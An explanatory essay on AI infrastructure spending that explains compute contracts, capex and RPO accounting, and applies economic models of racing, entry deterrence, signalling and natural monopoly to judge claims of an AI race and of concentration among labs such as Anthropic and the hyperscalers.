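# What spending on AI infrastructure reveals about concentration of power and racing between AI companies

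## How computing power for AI is bought and counted

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres that supply them with electricity and cooling. The industry calls this processing capacity compute. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta may invest up to $740 billion in 2026, mostly in chips and data centres, according to Financial Times figures cited by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has signed deals for roughly $800 billion of future capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had $98.8 billion of signed but undelivered business at the end of March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities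 regulator.

Many observers read sums like these as signs of a race between AI companies, or of a few owners' growing control over the most capable systems. To judge these readings, it helps to know what each sum includes. The $740 billion is one year's spending. The $800 billion combines various promises, some of which run to 2036, and the $98.8 billion is a seller's tally of future revenue. The same dollars can be counted in more than one of these figures.

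### From chip designer to customer

The supply chain begins with chip designers. Nvidia designs graphics processors (GPUs) for AI work, Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Nvidia relies on other companies, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, to make its chips. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists this dependence among the risks to CoreWeave's business.

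The chips then need a building with power, and some data-centre owners provide only that. Applied Digital, a developer in Dallas, will supply 150 megawatts of capacity to an unnamed cloud company under an 18-year lease worth about $5.4 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26% After Landing $5.4 Billion*. It expects to start delivering the space in 2028 and earns nothing from the lease until then. In the meantime, it pays for construction with its own equity, a partner's money and project loans.

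A cloud provider fills such a building with servers and rents out their processing power. The largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and the Dutch firm Nebius, are known as neoclouds. CoreWeave leases most of its sites and buys the servers. According to the engineer Glenn Lockwood, it rents out whole clusters of chips for fixed terms, and customers pay 15–25% of the contract value in advance.

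The tenants include AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Here, a lab is any developer of frontier models (those among the most capable at a given date), whether or not it owns data centres. The customers at the end of the supply chain are the firms and individuals who pay to use Claude or ChatGPT. Their payments must eventually cover all upstream costs, and until they do, investors and lenders make up the difference.

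One company can play several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and develops its own models. Meta operates data centres on a vast scale and also rents capacity from others. Verdict reported that it reserved about $21 billion of CoreWeave's capacity to December 2032.

### Who loses if demand fails

The simplest way for a lab to get compute is to rent it from a cloud provider and pay for what it uses. If the lab's customers disappear, the lab stops renting and the provider is left with idle chips. Providers of AI compute sell little on these terms. CoreWeave, for example, earned 98% of its revenue from committed contracts in the first quarter of 2026. Labs also have a reason to avoid on-demand rental, because short-term capacity usually costs more per unit, as Anthropic notes in its prospectus for a stock-market listing.

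Most large deals instead reserve capacity for years under a take-or-pay term, which makes the customer pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA, 2026) quotes an earlier, confidential draft of the company's prospectus, seen by Reuters: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The lab bears the loss on unused capacity, but the loss falls back on the provider if the lab runs out of money, so the contract's value to the provider depends on the lab's credit.

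Some reservations are easier to cancel. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* (2026) reported that Anthropic had "committed" nearly $45 billion to SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but under the terms in the regulatory filing behind the story, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, and Tom's Hardware puts the full rate at about $3.1 billion a month. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can leave for roughly $9 billion, or three months' fees. SpaceX can also leave, and it would keep the chips.

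An equipment lease gives the lab the use of particular machines. Anthropic has five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for TPU-based capacity, at about $161.2 billion in rent before interest, and neither party can cancel except on default. Under the Anthropic Direct plan, outside partners supply the land, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). The lab bears any loss during the lease, and whoever owns the machines afterwards bears the risk that five-year-old chips will be worth little.

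Finally, a company can build its own data centre and buy the chips, as the hyperscalers do. It then bears the whole loss if demand falls short, but it keeps the asset. A company with a large cloud or advertising business has more uses for idle servers than a lab that sells only AI models.

A cloud company's leases can last longer than its customer contracts. CoreWeave's customer contracts run for about five years on average, while a lease it has signed for a campus in New Jersey will run for an initial 15 years. CoreWeave could therefore owe rent for up to ten years with no customer contract to cover it. The company warns investors that it would bear the cost of leasing more capacity than its customers pay for.

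### What the accounting terms measure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Reported capex is money already spent. A forecast of next year's capex doesn't commit the company to spending that amount, although some of it may rest on binding orders. Reported capex can also leave out equipment that a company has added but not yet paid for. CoreWeave paid $7.7 billion in cash for property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, and its accounts list another $4.6 billion that it still owed for additions.

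A commitment is a promise to buy or rent compute in the future, and whether it is binding depends on the contract's terms. Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Reuters found $518 billion in commitments to six partners in the company's draft prospectus. About $414 billion of that, or 80%, was due to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom under largely binding terms. The rest was $84.5 billion in mostly cancellable capacity from xAI and a supply agreement with the chip designer AMD that Anthropic expected to exceed $20 billion. A month later, Tom's Hardware estimated a total of $782–807 billion, which included new and enlarged deals and a further $125–150 billion of estimated TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic left its own total blank in the public filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that a similar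 MarketWatch estimate, of up to $807 billion, mixes obligations with potential spending and should not be treated as a measure of fixed liabilities. The difference between that estimate and the $518 billion also does not measure a month's growth in commitments.

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are roughly the seller's side of the same promises. They measure the value of binding contracts that the seller has not yet recorded as revenue. Companies adjust the contracts' face value to calculate RPO. CoreWeave, for example, deducts its estimates of credits for poor service, revenue lost to late delivery, and reserved capacity that it has the right to resell. It expects to record 36% of its $98.8 billion RPO as revenue within two years, 39% in the two years after that, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. "Revenue backlog", a term common in press releases, is a broader measure.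 At the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported a backlog of $66.8 billion and an RPO of $60.7 billion.

A seller must deliver contracted computing power before it can earn revenue from it. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3,100 megawatts of power but just over 850 megawatts in operation, so most of the power it was counting on was not yet running.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. It describes a past period and doesn't commit anyone to future spending. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's operations brought in $2,984 million and its capital expenditure was $7,695 million, so its free cash flow was minus $4,711 million. A company with negative free cash flow can still have money to spend. CoreWeave raised about $3.3 billion in new debt and $2.0 billion from selling shares privately in the same quarter, but it can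 keep building only while lenders and investors supply the money.

### Why contracts come in gigawatts

Companies quote many of these deals in electrical power as well as dollars. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, for example, is reported as both $300 billion and 4.5 gigawatts in TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. Power limits how many chips a site can run, and it is often the hardest thing to obtain. According to Saxena (2026) in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, a single hyperscaler site draws from 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt, and a gigawatt is the output of a nuclear reactor. A figure in gigawatts also stays the same when chip prices change.

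Power capacity is an incomplete measure of compute. Newer chips do more work per watt, so two one-gigawatt sites built three years apart provide different amounts of compute. Capacity also doesn't show what a contract's price includes. Applied Digital's lease comes to about $2 million per megawatt per year, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle comes to about $13 million. The comparison is rough because the two deals may define a megawatt differently, but most of the gap exists because Applied Digital is renting out a building with power, while Oracle is to supply the chips as well.

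### One project, several totals

Suppose a lab signs a five-year, $10 billion take-or-pay contract with a cloud provider. To deliver, the provider buys $6 billion of chips, and the chip designer pays a manufacturer $2 billion to make them. This example leaves out the costs of electricity and buildings.

| Company | What it reports | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Purchase commitment | $10 billion |
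| Cloud provider | RPO | $10 billion |
| Cloud provider | Capital expenditure | $6 billion |
| Chip designer | Revenue | $6 billion |

The lab will pay the provider $10 billion, from which the provider intends to recover its $6 billion of capex. The designer's $6 billion of revenue is that same capex, recorded by the seller. Adding the provider's RPO, its capex and the designer's revenue therefore counts the same money more than once and gives $22 billion, or $32 billion with the lab's own disclosure.

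Statisticians who measure national output avoid this by counting only the value each firm adds to what it buys. By that method, the provider adds $4 billion ($10 billion minus $6 billion), the designer adds $4 billion and the manufacturer adds $2 billion, which again totals $10 billion. Combining figures from different years can also count the same money twice. If the provider delivers evenly, $2 billion moves from its RPO to its revenue each year, so adding this year's RPO to next year's revenue counts next year's $2 billion twice.

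Figures in news reports on AI spending are easy to count twice or overstate. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) traces the hyperscalers' capex into the soaring sales of memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix and Micron, so a tally of "AI investment" that included both would count the memory twice. Meta's $21 billion deal with CoreWeave brought the total value of their contracts to $35 billion, and someone collecting headlines could easily add the two numbers. Treating a deal's maximum value as committed spending also inflates totals. The $27 billion in The Decoder's *Meta signs $27 billion cloud deal with Nebius* consists of $12 billion for dedicated capacity and "up to" $15 billion for more.

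### Four claims that rest on the same sums

Writers on AI use these figures to support four claims, often in the same paragraph. Each needs different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

One explanation for this spending is that the companies are racing. Here, a race means that each company spends more, or sooner, because a rival may get ahead, than it would if the rival were held back too. Spending figures alone can't establish this, because they don't show what a company would have spent if its rival had been held back too. Growing demand can also lead companies to spend more. Anthropic says that its customers want more than its compute can supply, and a company in that position would buy more chips even without a rival.

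Another claim is that ownership is becoming more concentrated, meaning that a few owners hold a growing share of compute or of the frontier models built with it. If every owner doubled its stock of chips, spending would be enormous but each owner's share would stay the same, so a large total is not evidence of concentration. Showing a change requires each owner's holdings at two dates and a decent estimate of everyone else's.

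Owners of compute can control the frontier models only if they can withhold the compute, raise its price or attach conditions, and contracts can prevent them from doing so. Broadcom cannot cancel its leases with Anthropic unless there is a default, but SpaceX will soon be able to end its agreement on 90 days' notice. According to CNA, Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if others limit, reprice or end its access to compute. It also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers and investors while developing rival models.

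The last claim is about intentions, for example that a company spends to reach some decisive capability first or to shut competitors out. Buying chips is consistent with either aim, but also with planning to serve more customers next year. How a company uses its compute is slightly better evidence. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, with most of the rest going to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That rules out the idea that Anthropic buys compute only to meet current orders, but it doesn't show whether the research is meant to beat a rival or to produce something to sell in 2028.

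## What economic theory says spending can reveal about a race

Economic models show which situations lead firms to spend heavily and what else an observer should see in each. They can't show what an AI company would have spent if its rivals had been held back too.

### Two games with the same spending

Suppose two firms each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a small or a large data centre. The table gives their profits, in made-up units, under two sets of assumptions.

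| What the firms build | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 10 each | 8 each |
| One large, one small | 14 for the large, 2 for the small | 12 for the large, 8 for the small |
| Both large | 5 each | 12 each |

In Game A, if a firm's rival builds a small data centre, the firm earns 14 by building a large one and 10 by building a small one. If the rival builds large, the firm earns 5 by building large and 2 by building small. Building large pays more either way, so both firms do it and each earns 5, although each would have earned 10 if both had built small. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In Game B, a large data centre earns 12 and a small one earns 8 whatever the rival does, perhaps because each firm has its own customers waiting, so both firms build large here too.

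Someone who saw only the two large data centres could not tell which game the firms were playing. But a binding limit that kept both data centres small would raise each firm's profit from 5 to 10 in Game A and lower it from 12 to 8 in Game B.

The limit has to bind both firms. A firm that builds small alone in Game A earns 2 instead of 5, so a company's refusal to slow down unilaterally is consistent with either game. Limiting only one firm doesn't help either, because the other would still build large to earn 14.

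### Building to keep a rival out

In Game A, neither firm's choice changes what the other does. Firms may also invest to change a rival's decision, which economists call strategic investment. Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Strategic Investment*, compare such investment with the amount a firm would invest if its rival could never observe the investment.

The classic case is an established firm facing a possible newcomer. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that existing firms keep newcomers out when they have enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. Capacity deters entry partly because the investment in it is irreversible. The firms need not use all of it while nobody enters, so the argument predicts some idle plants.

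The threat behind the idle plant may not be credible. Once a newcomer has entered, flooding the market would hurt the established firm too, and it might prefer to share. According to AUEB's lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Spence's result depended on an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect, meaning it relied on a threat the firm would not carry out. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) examines how a firm's decisions before entry affect what a newcomer expects afterwards. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $3 to build and $1 to run. Before building, the firm will expand only if it can sell at more than $4. After building, it will keep producing at any price above $1, so a newcomer has good reason to expect low prices. In Dixit's version, the firm builds capacity that it would actually use.

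Idle servers are a poor test of deterrence. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000) found that idle capacity can arise when firms need time to build and then compete on price. The size of an investment is also an unreliable guide. In the model of *Investment Flexibility as a Barrier to Entry* (2017), an established firm can sometimes keep a competitor out by investing earlier, even if it invests less than the competitor would.

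Firms also seem to build excess capacity to deter entrants less often than theory suggests. In 38 chemical product industries, established firms rarely did so, and they invested in much the same way as newcomers. The theory fits AI only loosely, because most of the largest builders are already in the market, and the threat of a price war is a weak deterrent while customers want more compute than anyone can supply.

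### Building before a rival does

Rivalry can affect the timing of investment as well as its size. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. Suppose adoption gets cheaper every year and the first adopter earns extra profit until the other follows. Each firm would like to wait for a low price, but the other could then adopt just before it. Each therefore plans to adopt earlier, until going first is worth no more than going second.

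This result may not hold if the gain from going first is small enough, because both firms can then wait and adopt late together. The equal division of profits also does not generally hold for three or more firms, and the AI industry has more than two serious competitors.

The same fear can produce a building boom in a weak market. Suppose two landowners are each waiting for rents to rise before replacing an old office block, and whoever builds first will take tenants from the other. If demand weakens, rents are less likely to rise enough for both to build comfortably, so each has more reason to worry about being second. Both may then build at once while property values fall. Each is responding sensibly to the other, even though the result looks irrational from outside.

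Overbuilding doesn't by itself establish that firms feared pre-emption, because misjudged demand could produce much the same glut of data centres. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares AI data centres with the telecom fibre of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful but was often built at the wrong time and with the wrong financing.

A race can also end early because the firms that are behind drop out. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, a firm with a tiny head start can pre-empt its rivals. Whether this happens depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader, because a firm that can't has little reason to keep spending. Heavy spending by several AI labs at once would then suggest that the laggards either think they can still overtake the leader or expect to make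 money without doing so.

### Races over safety and speed

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include spending. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

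A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, and all of them start at the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

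With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity between two teams falls by half, both choose complete safety.

In this model, a team's capability is a matter of luck, so no team can buy more of it. Teams race by taking weaker precautions, which a lab could do without spending more on chips. Two labs with the same capital budget could therefore be racing to very different degrees.

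*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how each lab divides its compute between customers, research into more capable models and research into safety. A lab gains by arriving first but bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This would take 69 months if all three followed the same rule on the shares of compute that go to research.

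The rule behind the 69-month period is drastic, since Gan's own formula for the arrival date implies that it leaves less than 0.1% of compute for capability research. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% would add only about four months, because the labs' total compute keeps doubling every six months.

In this model, total compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs decide, so racing changes how they use their chips but not how many they buy. Gan assumes the race from the start. He sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put half their compute into capability research, and he leaves customer services out of their payoffs. The model can therefore show what a race of a given strength would do, but not whether a real lab is in one.

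Shared danger can also lead firms to restrain themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop their capabilities while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with the safety threshold. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible and depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do, so knowing every profit and every risk would not be enough to predict whether the firms would race.

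Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so it doesn't predict budgets either. Its results differ from the 2013 model's on whether firms should know about each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, with two teams and the values used above, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when both teams' capabilities are public. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives them a reason to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond over time, and a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts.

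Other recent models treat countries as the players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states that each choose to race or pause, and the costs of racing can exceed the benefits of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players. Its discussion of limitations relates this assumption to the United States and China but acknowledges that private companies may be players too. Neither model lets readers infer a company's motives from its capital budget.

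### What a data centre signals

Outsiders can also learn something that a company knows about itself from its investments. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates how this works with education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1. This is worthwhile for the more productive workers, who spend 0.75, but not for the less productive ones, who would have to spend 1.5. Employers can therefore use education to tell the two groups apart, even though in this example it teaches nobody anything useful.

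The signal works only because better workers need less money or effort to send it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

A data centre can separate confident companies from bluffing ones in the same way. A company that expects plenty of paying customers will recover much of the cost, while a company that is bluffing will bear most of it. But a data centre also costs less to a company that can borrow cheaply or use spare servers in its advertising business, so building one may be better evidence of a company's wealth than of its confidence in AI. The company need not intend to send a signal, just as Spence points out that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling.

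Announcements are different because they cost almost nothing to make, and economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a company plans to build 6 gigawatts of capacity but wants its rivals to believe it plans to build 10. The rivals know it has a reason to exaggerate, so they may accept that the plan is large but ignore the exact number.

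According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, cheap talk can reveal everything when the sender and receiver have the same interests, and nothing useful when their interests are completely opposed. A lab and its chip supplier both want the factory to be the right size, so the lab has some reason to give the supplier an honest forecast. It has much less reason to be honest with a competitor. A public announcement reaches suppliers, competitors and investors.

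Many AI deals fall between cheap talk and a finished building. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk, meaning free and unverifiable statements, and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A plan is close to cheap talk if the company can cancel it for free, and more informative if cancelling incurs a fee. By this standard, Anthropic's non-cancellable leases with Broadcom are better evidence of its plans than a deal it can leave by paying three months' fees.

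A data centre is stronger evidence still, but only to the extent that its owner cannot get the money back. *Entry Deterrence Macroeconomic Equilibria* (2024) repeats the standard point that a firm must be unable to resell its equipment for the purchase to signal that it will stay in the market. The building and its grid connection can't be moved, but the chips are easier to resell or rent out, especially while they are scarce, so buying them during a boom commits the owner to less than their price suggests. Chips also age, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* warns that a data centre's economic life may be shorter than its financing period, in which case the owner can still owe money on it after it no longer deters rivals.

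A costly signal is better evidence that a company means to build than an announcement is. But it doesn't show why the company is building, because both firms build large in both Game A and Game B.

### Four observations that could separate a race from demand

A company's reaction to news that affects only its rival is useful evidence of whether the two are racing. In Game B, a firm's profit doesn't depend on the other firm, so it has no reason to change its plans. Ellison describes a similar test by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, who studied airlines threatened by the low-cost carrier Southwest. When Southwest was about to operate at both ends of a route but did not yet fly between those airports, the airlines already on the route cut their fares, even though demand for the route had not changed. Ellison adds that this test is imperfect because an airline that expects a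 new competitor may change its fares for reasons other than keeping it out.

For AI, the best test would be an event like a refused building permit or a failed loan at one company. If its rival then slows down, the rival was probably building partly to stay ahead. If the rival speeds up to serve customers whom the delayed company can't supply, demand is the better explanation. A rival's new model is a poor test because everyone also learns from it what more compute can achieve. If the rival doesn't react, the companies could still be in Game A, where building large is best whatever the other does. The test works better if companies can adjust the size or date of a project.

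Comparing AI labs with firms that don't compete for their customers could also help show whether rivalry drives spending. If a drug company that buys chips for its own research expands as quickly as the labs, the likely causes are ones that affect both, such as better chips or cheap credit. If only direct competitors expand, rivalry becomes a more plausible cause.

Ellison used this kind of comparison in joint research on 63 branded drugs that were about to lose patent protection. Generic drug makers tend to stay out of very small markets and enter very large ones whatever the branded drug's maker does, so efforts to deter them should matter most in mid-sized markets. Advertising was lowest in the second-smallest fifth of markets, where entry was most uncertain. This fits deterrence, because advertising a branded drug can also increase demand for its generic copies. The statistical evidence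 was only marginal even with 63 drugs, and AI has far fewer large builders to compare.

Companies' willingness to accept a shared limit would distinguish the games most directly, because the limit doubles profits in Game A and cuts them by a third in Game B. But public support for a limit is weak evidence, especially from a company that expects no limit, because it commits the company to nothing. The labs' calls for a coordinated slowdown would be much better evidence if the labs also signed a binding, verifiable agreement. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but a company in either game could have signed it because, as Gan notes, it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast labs develop AI.

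Even a firm's response to a proposed binding agreement would leave some doubt about its motives. A firm in Game A may refuse because it can't check whether its rival is complying, or accept for reasons unrelated to safety. The figures in Game A are the firms' profits, which might rise from 5 to 10 under a limit simply because customers pay more for scarce compute, an arrangement competition authorities would call a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established firms.

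Finally, a firm may sell compute to a rival. Suppose one firm has built large and the other small. The larger firm could add capacity and rent it to the smaller one, making both large. In Game A, the seller's profit before rent falls from 14 to 5 and the buyer's rises from 2 to 5. The seller loses 9 and the buyer gains only 3, so no rent would leave both better off. In Game B, the seller still earns 12 before rent and the buyer's profit rises from 8 to 12, so any rent below 4 that exceeds the seller's costs leaves both better off.

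The fact that SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic is therefore evidence against a simple Game A between the two companies. This evidence is not decisive, because a seller may need the cash, may have given up on catching the buyer, or may want to strengthen one rival against another.

### Why scale favours a few producers

The industry could become concentrated under either game, because a frontier model costs a great deal to train before it earns anything. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each unit of use then costs $1 to serve. A company that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit. If two companies sell 5 billion units each, their average cost is $3. A company with the whole market could therefore charge $2.50 and make a profit, while a company with half the market would lose money at that price.

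Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, apply this reasoning to large language models, the type behind ChatGPT. They point to the high fixed costs of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and the need for compute, data and specialised staff, which could make the market a natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They also examine the risk that the market tips towards one company and the effects of vertical integration, where a company operates at several stages of the supply chain. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier version of their paper, mentions growing incentives for AI companies to integrate with chip makers and providers of consumer products.

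Market growth reduces the advantage of size if training costs stay the same. If sales in the example rise tenfold and training still costs $10 billion, a single company has an average cost of $1.10 and two equal companies each have an average cost of $1.20, so the advantage falls from a dollar to ten cents. But if companies respond to the larger market by spending ten times as much on training, the averages return to $2 and $3. Whether scale keeps pushing companies out therefore depends on whether training budgets grow as quickly as sales.

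Korinek and Vipra's own evidence is mixed. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki entry on their paper, highlights fierce price competition and a new company that got close to the top within 17 months. That evidence predates the largest compute contracts of 2026, so it can't show whether a newcomer could still do the same. Renting compute makes entry easier because a lab doesn't need to own a data centre, but a newcomer must still find a provider with spare capacity.

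Concentration might even weaken a race. Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams usually meant less danger, and in Gan's baseline model each lab races harder when there are more labs. But capital spending could keep rising even after most competitors had dropped out. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and their energy supply, a dominant developer has stronger incentives to expand its compute when profits are highly concentrated, and competition weakens those incentives.

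## Capital spending in the companies' accounts

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report their capital expenditure (capex) every three months, and during the year they give investors a forecast of the annual total, called guidance. Between July and September 2026 they spent about $207 billion, up from $113 billion in the same months of 2025, according to a Financial Times count relayed by Finance.ua. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this quarter's spending equaled 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The companies' forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion.

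The table is in billions of dollars. Meta's quarterly results come from its own releases, Meta (2025) and Meta (2026). Alphabet's latest quarter comes from *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (ABC Color, 2026), and Microsoft's comes from *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). Fitzgerald collected most of the forecasts, and his first one for Microsoft is an estimate. The April forecasts for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta come from *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026).

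| $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, third quarter of 2025 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Capex, third quarter of 2026 | 75.8 | 51.4 | 45.2 | 34.9 |
| Capex, January–September 2026 | 172 | 132 | 118 | 86 |
| 2026 forecast at the start of the year | 200 | 175–185 | over 140 | 115–135 |
| 2026 forecast in April | 200 | 180–190 | 190 | 125–145 |
| 2026 forecast in July | 220 | 195–205 | 175 | 130–145 |
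| 2026 forecast in October | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 |
| Free cash flow, third quarter of 2025 | 1.3 | 24.5 | about 26 | 10.6 |
| Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | −33.5 | −9.1 | 18.6 | −2.1 |

Amazon's capital spending was about $78 billion in 2024 and $128 billion in 2025, according to the cash flow figures in its year-end release. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion over the same two years.

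The four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Meta's quarter of negative free cash flow was its first since it went public in 2012. In addition to capex, a European Commission fine and the cost of building up stocks of TPU systems for sale reduced Alphabet's cash flow.

### Why figures for the same quarter differ

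Fitzgerald puts the third-quarter total at over $210 billion, about $3 billion more than the Financial Times, and the whole difference comes from Amazon. Fitzgerald uses $78.7 billion for Amazon, including finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. The Financial Times uses $75.8 billion. The Straits Times' *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (2026) gives $77.3 billion, which probably counts purchases before Amazon deducts incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales.

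The two figures for Amazon's free cash flow are consistent but cover different periods. The minus $42.4 billion in Amazon's third-quarter release (2026) is for the twelve months to September, while the Financial Times' minus $33.5 billion is for the third quarter alone. The twelve-month figure was minus $7.6 billion in June, so it fell by $34.8 billion when the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the total. Amazon had about $1.3 billion of free cash flow in the earlier quarter, so the figure for the third quarter of 2026 was about minus $33.5 billion. The Straits Times described the $42.4 billion as a "massive cash burn in the third quarter" in its opening sentence, although it gave the correct period further down.

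The choice of definition matters much more for Microsoft. Its capex including finance leases rose 30% in a year, but its cash payments for property and equipment rose 103%, to $39.4 billion, according to the market-news site Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). On the first measure, Microsoft's spending grew far more slowly than that of the other three companies, but on the second it grew faster than Meta's capex, which rose 80%. Microsoft's free cash flow deducts only the cash payments. Deducting the full $45.2 billion, including finance leases, would leave about $13 billion, and Microsoft would still be the only one of the four with a positive figure.

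The annual forecasts are also less precise than they appear. Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, so its forecast of $220 billion leaves $48 billion for the fourth quarter. If it spent as much as in the third quarter, it would end the year near $248 billion. The $740 billion estimate for all four companies uses Amazon's $220 billion forecast and the top of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges.

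### Forecasts that rise together

If the companies were matching one another's spending, one company's forecast should tend to rise after another's does. The reporting calendar makes this hard to observe. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all announced higher spending on 29 April 2026, too close together for any of them to be responding to the others' new figures. They could still have been responding to what rivals said in January, or to what they expected rivals to say in April.

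Amazon raised its forecast in July, a quarter after the other three. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the increase mainly to higher memory chip prices, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), though the timing is also consistent with Amazon imitating the others. In April, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had likewise attributed about $25 billion of his company's $190 billion forecast to more expensive components, and Meta gave a similar explanation.

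Higher prices can raise every company's spending forecast at once without any of them buying an extra chip. These prices are consistent with a race, since companies trying to outbuild each other would bid up the price of memory, but so would companies trying to serve a surge of customers.

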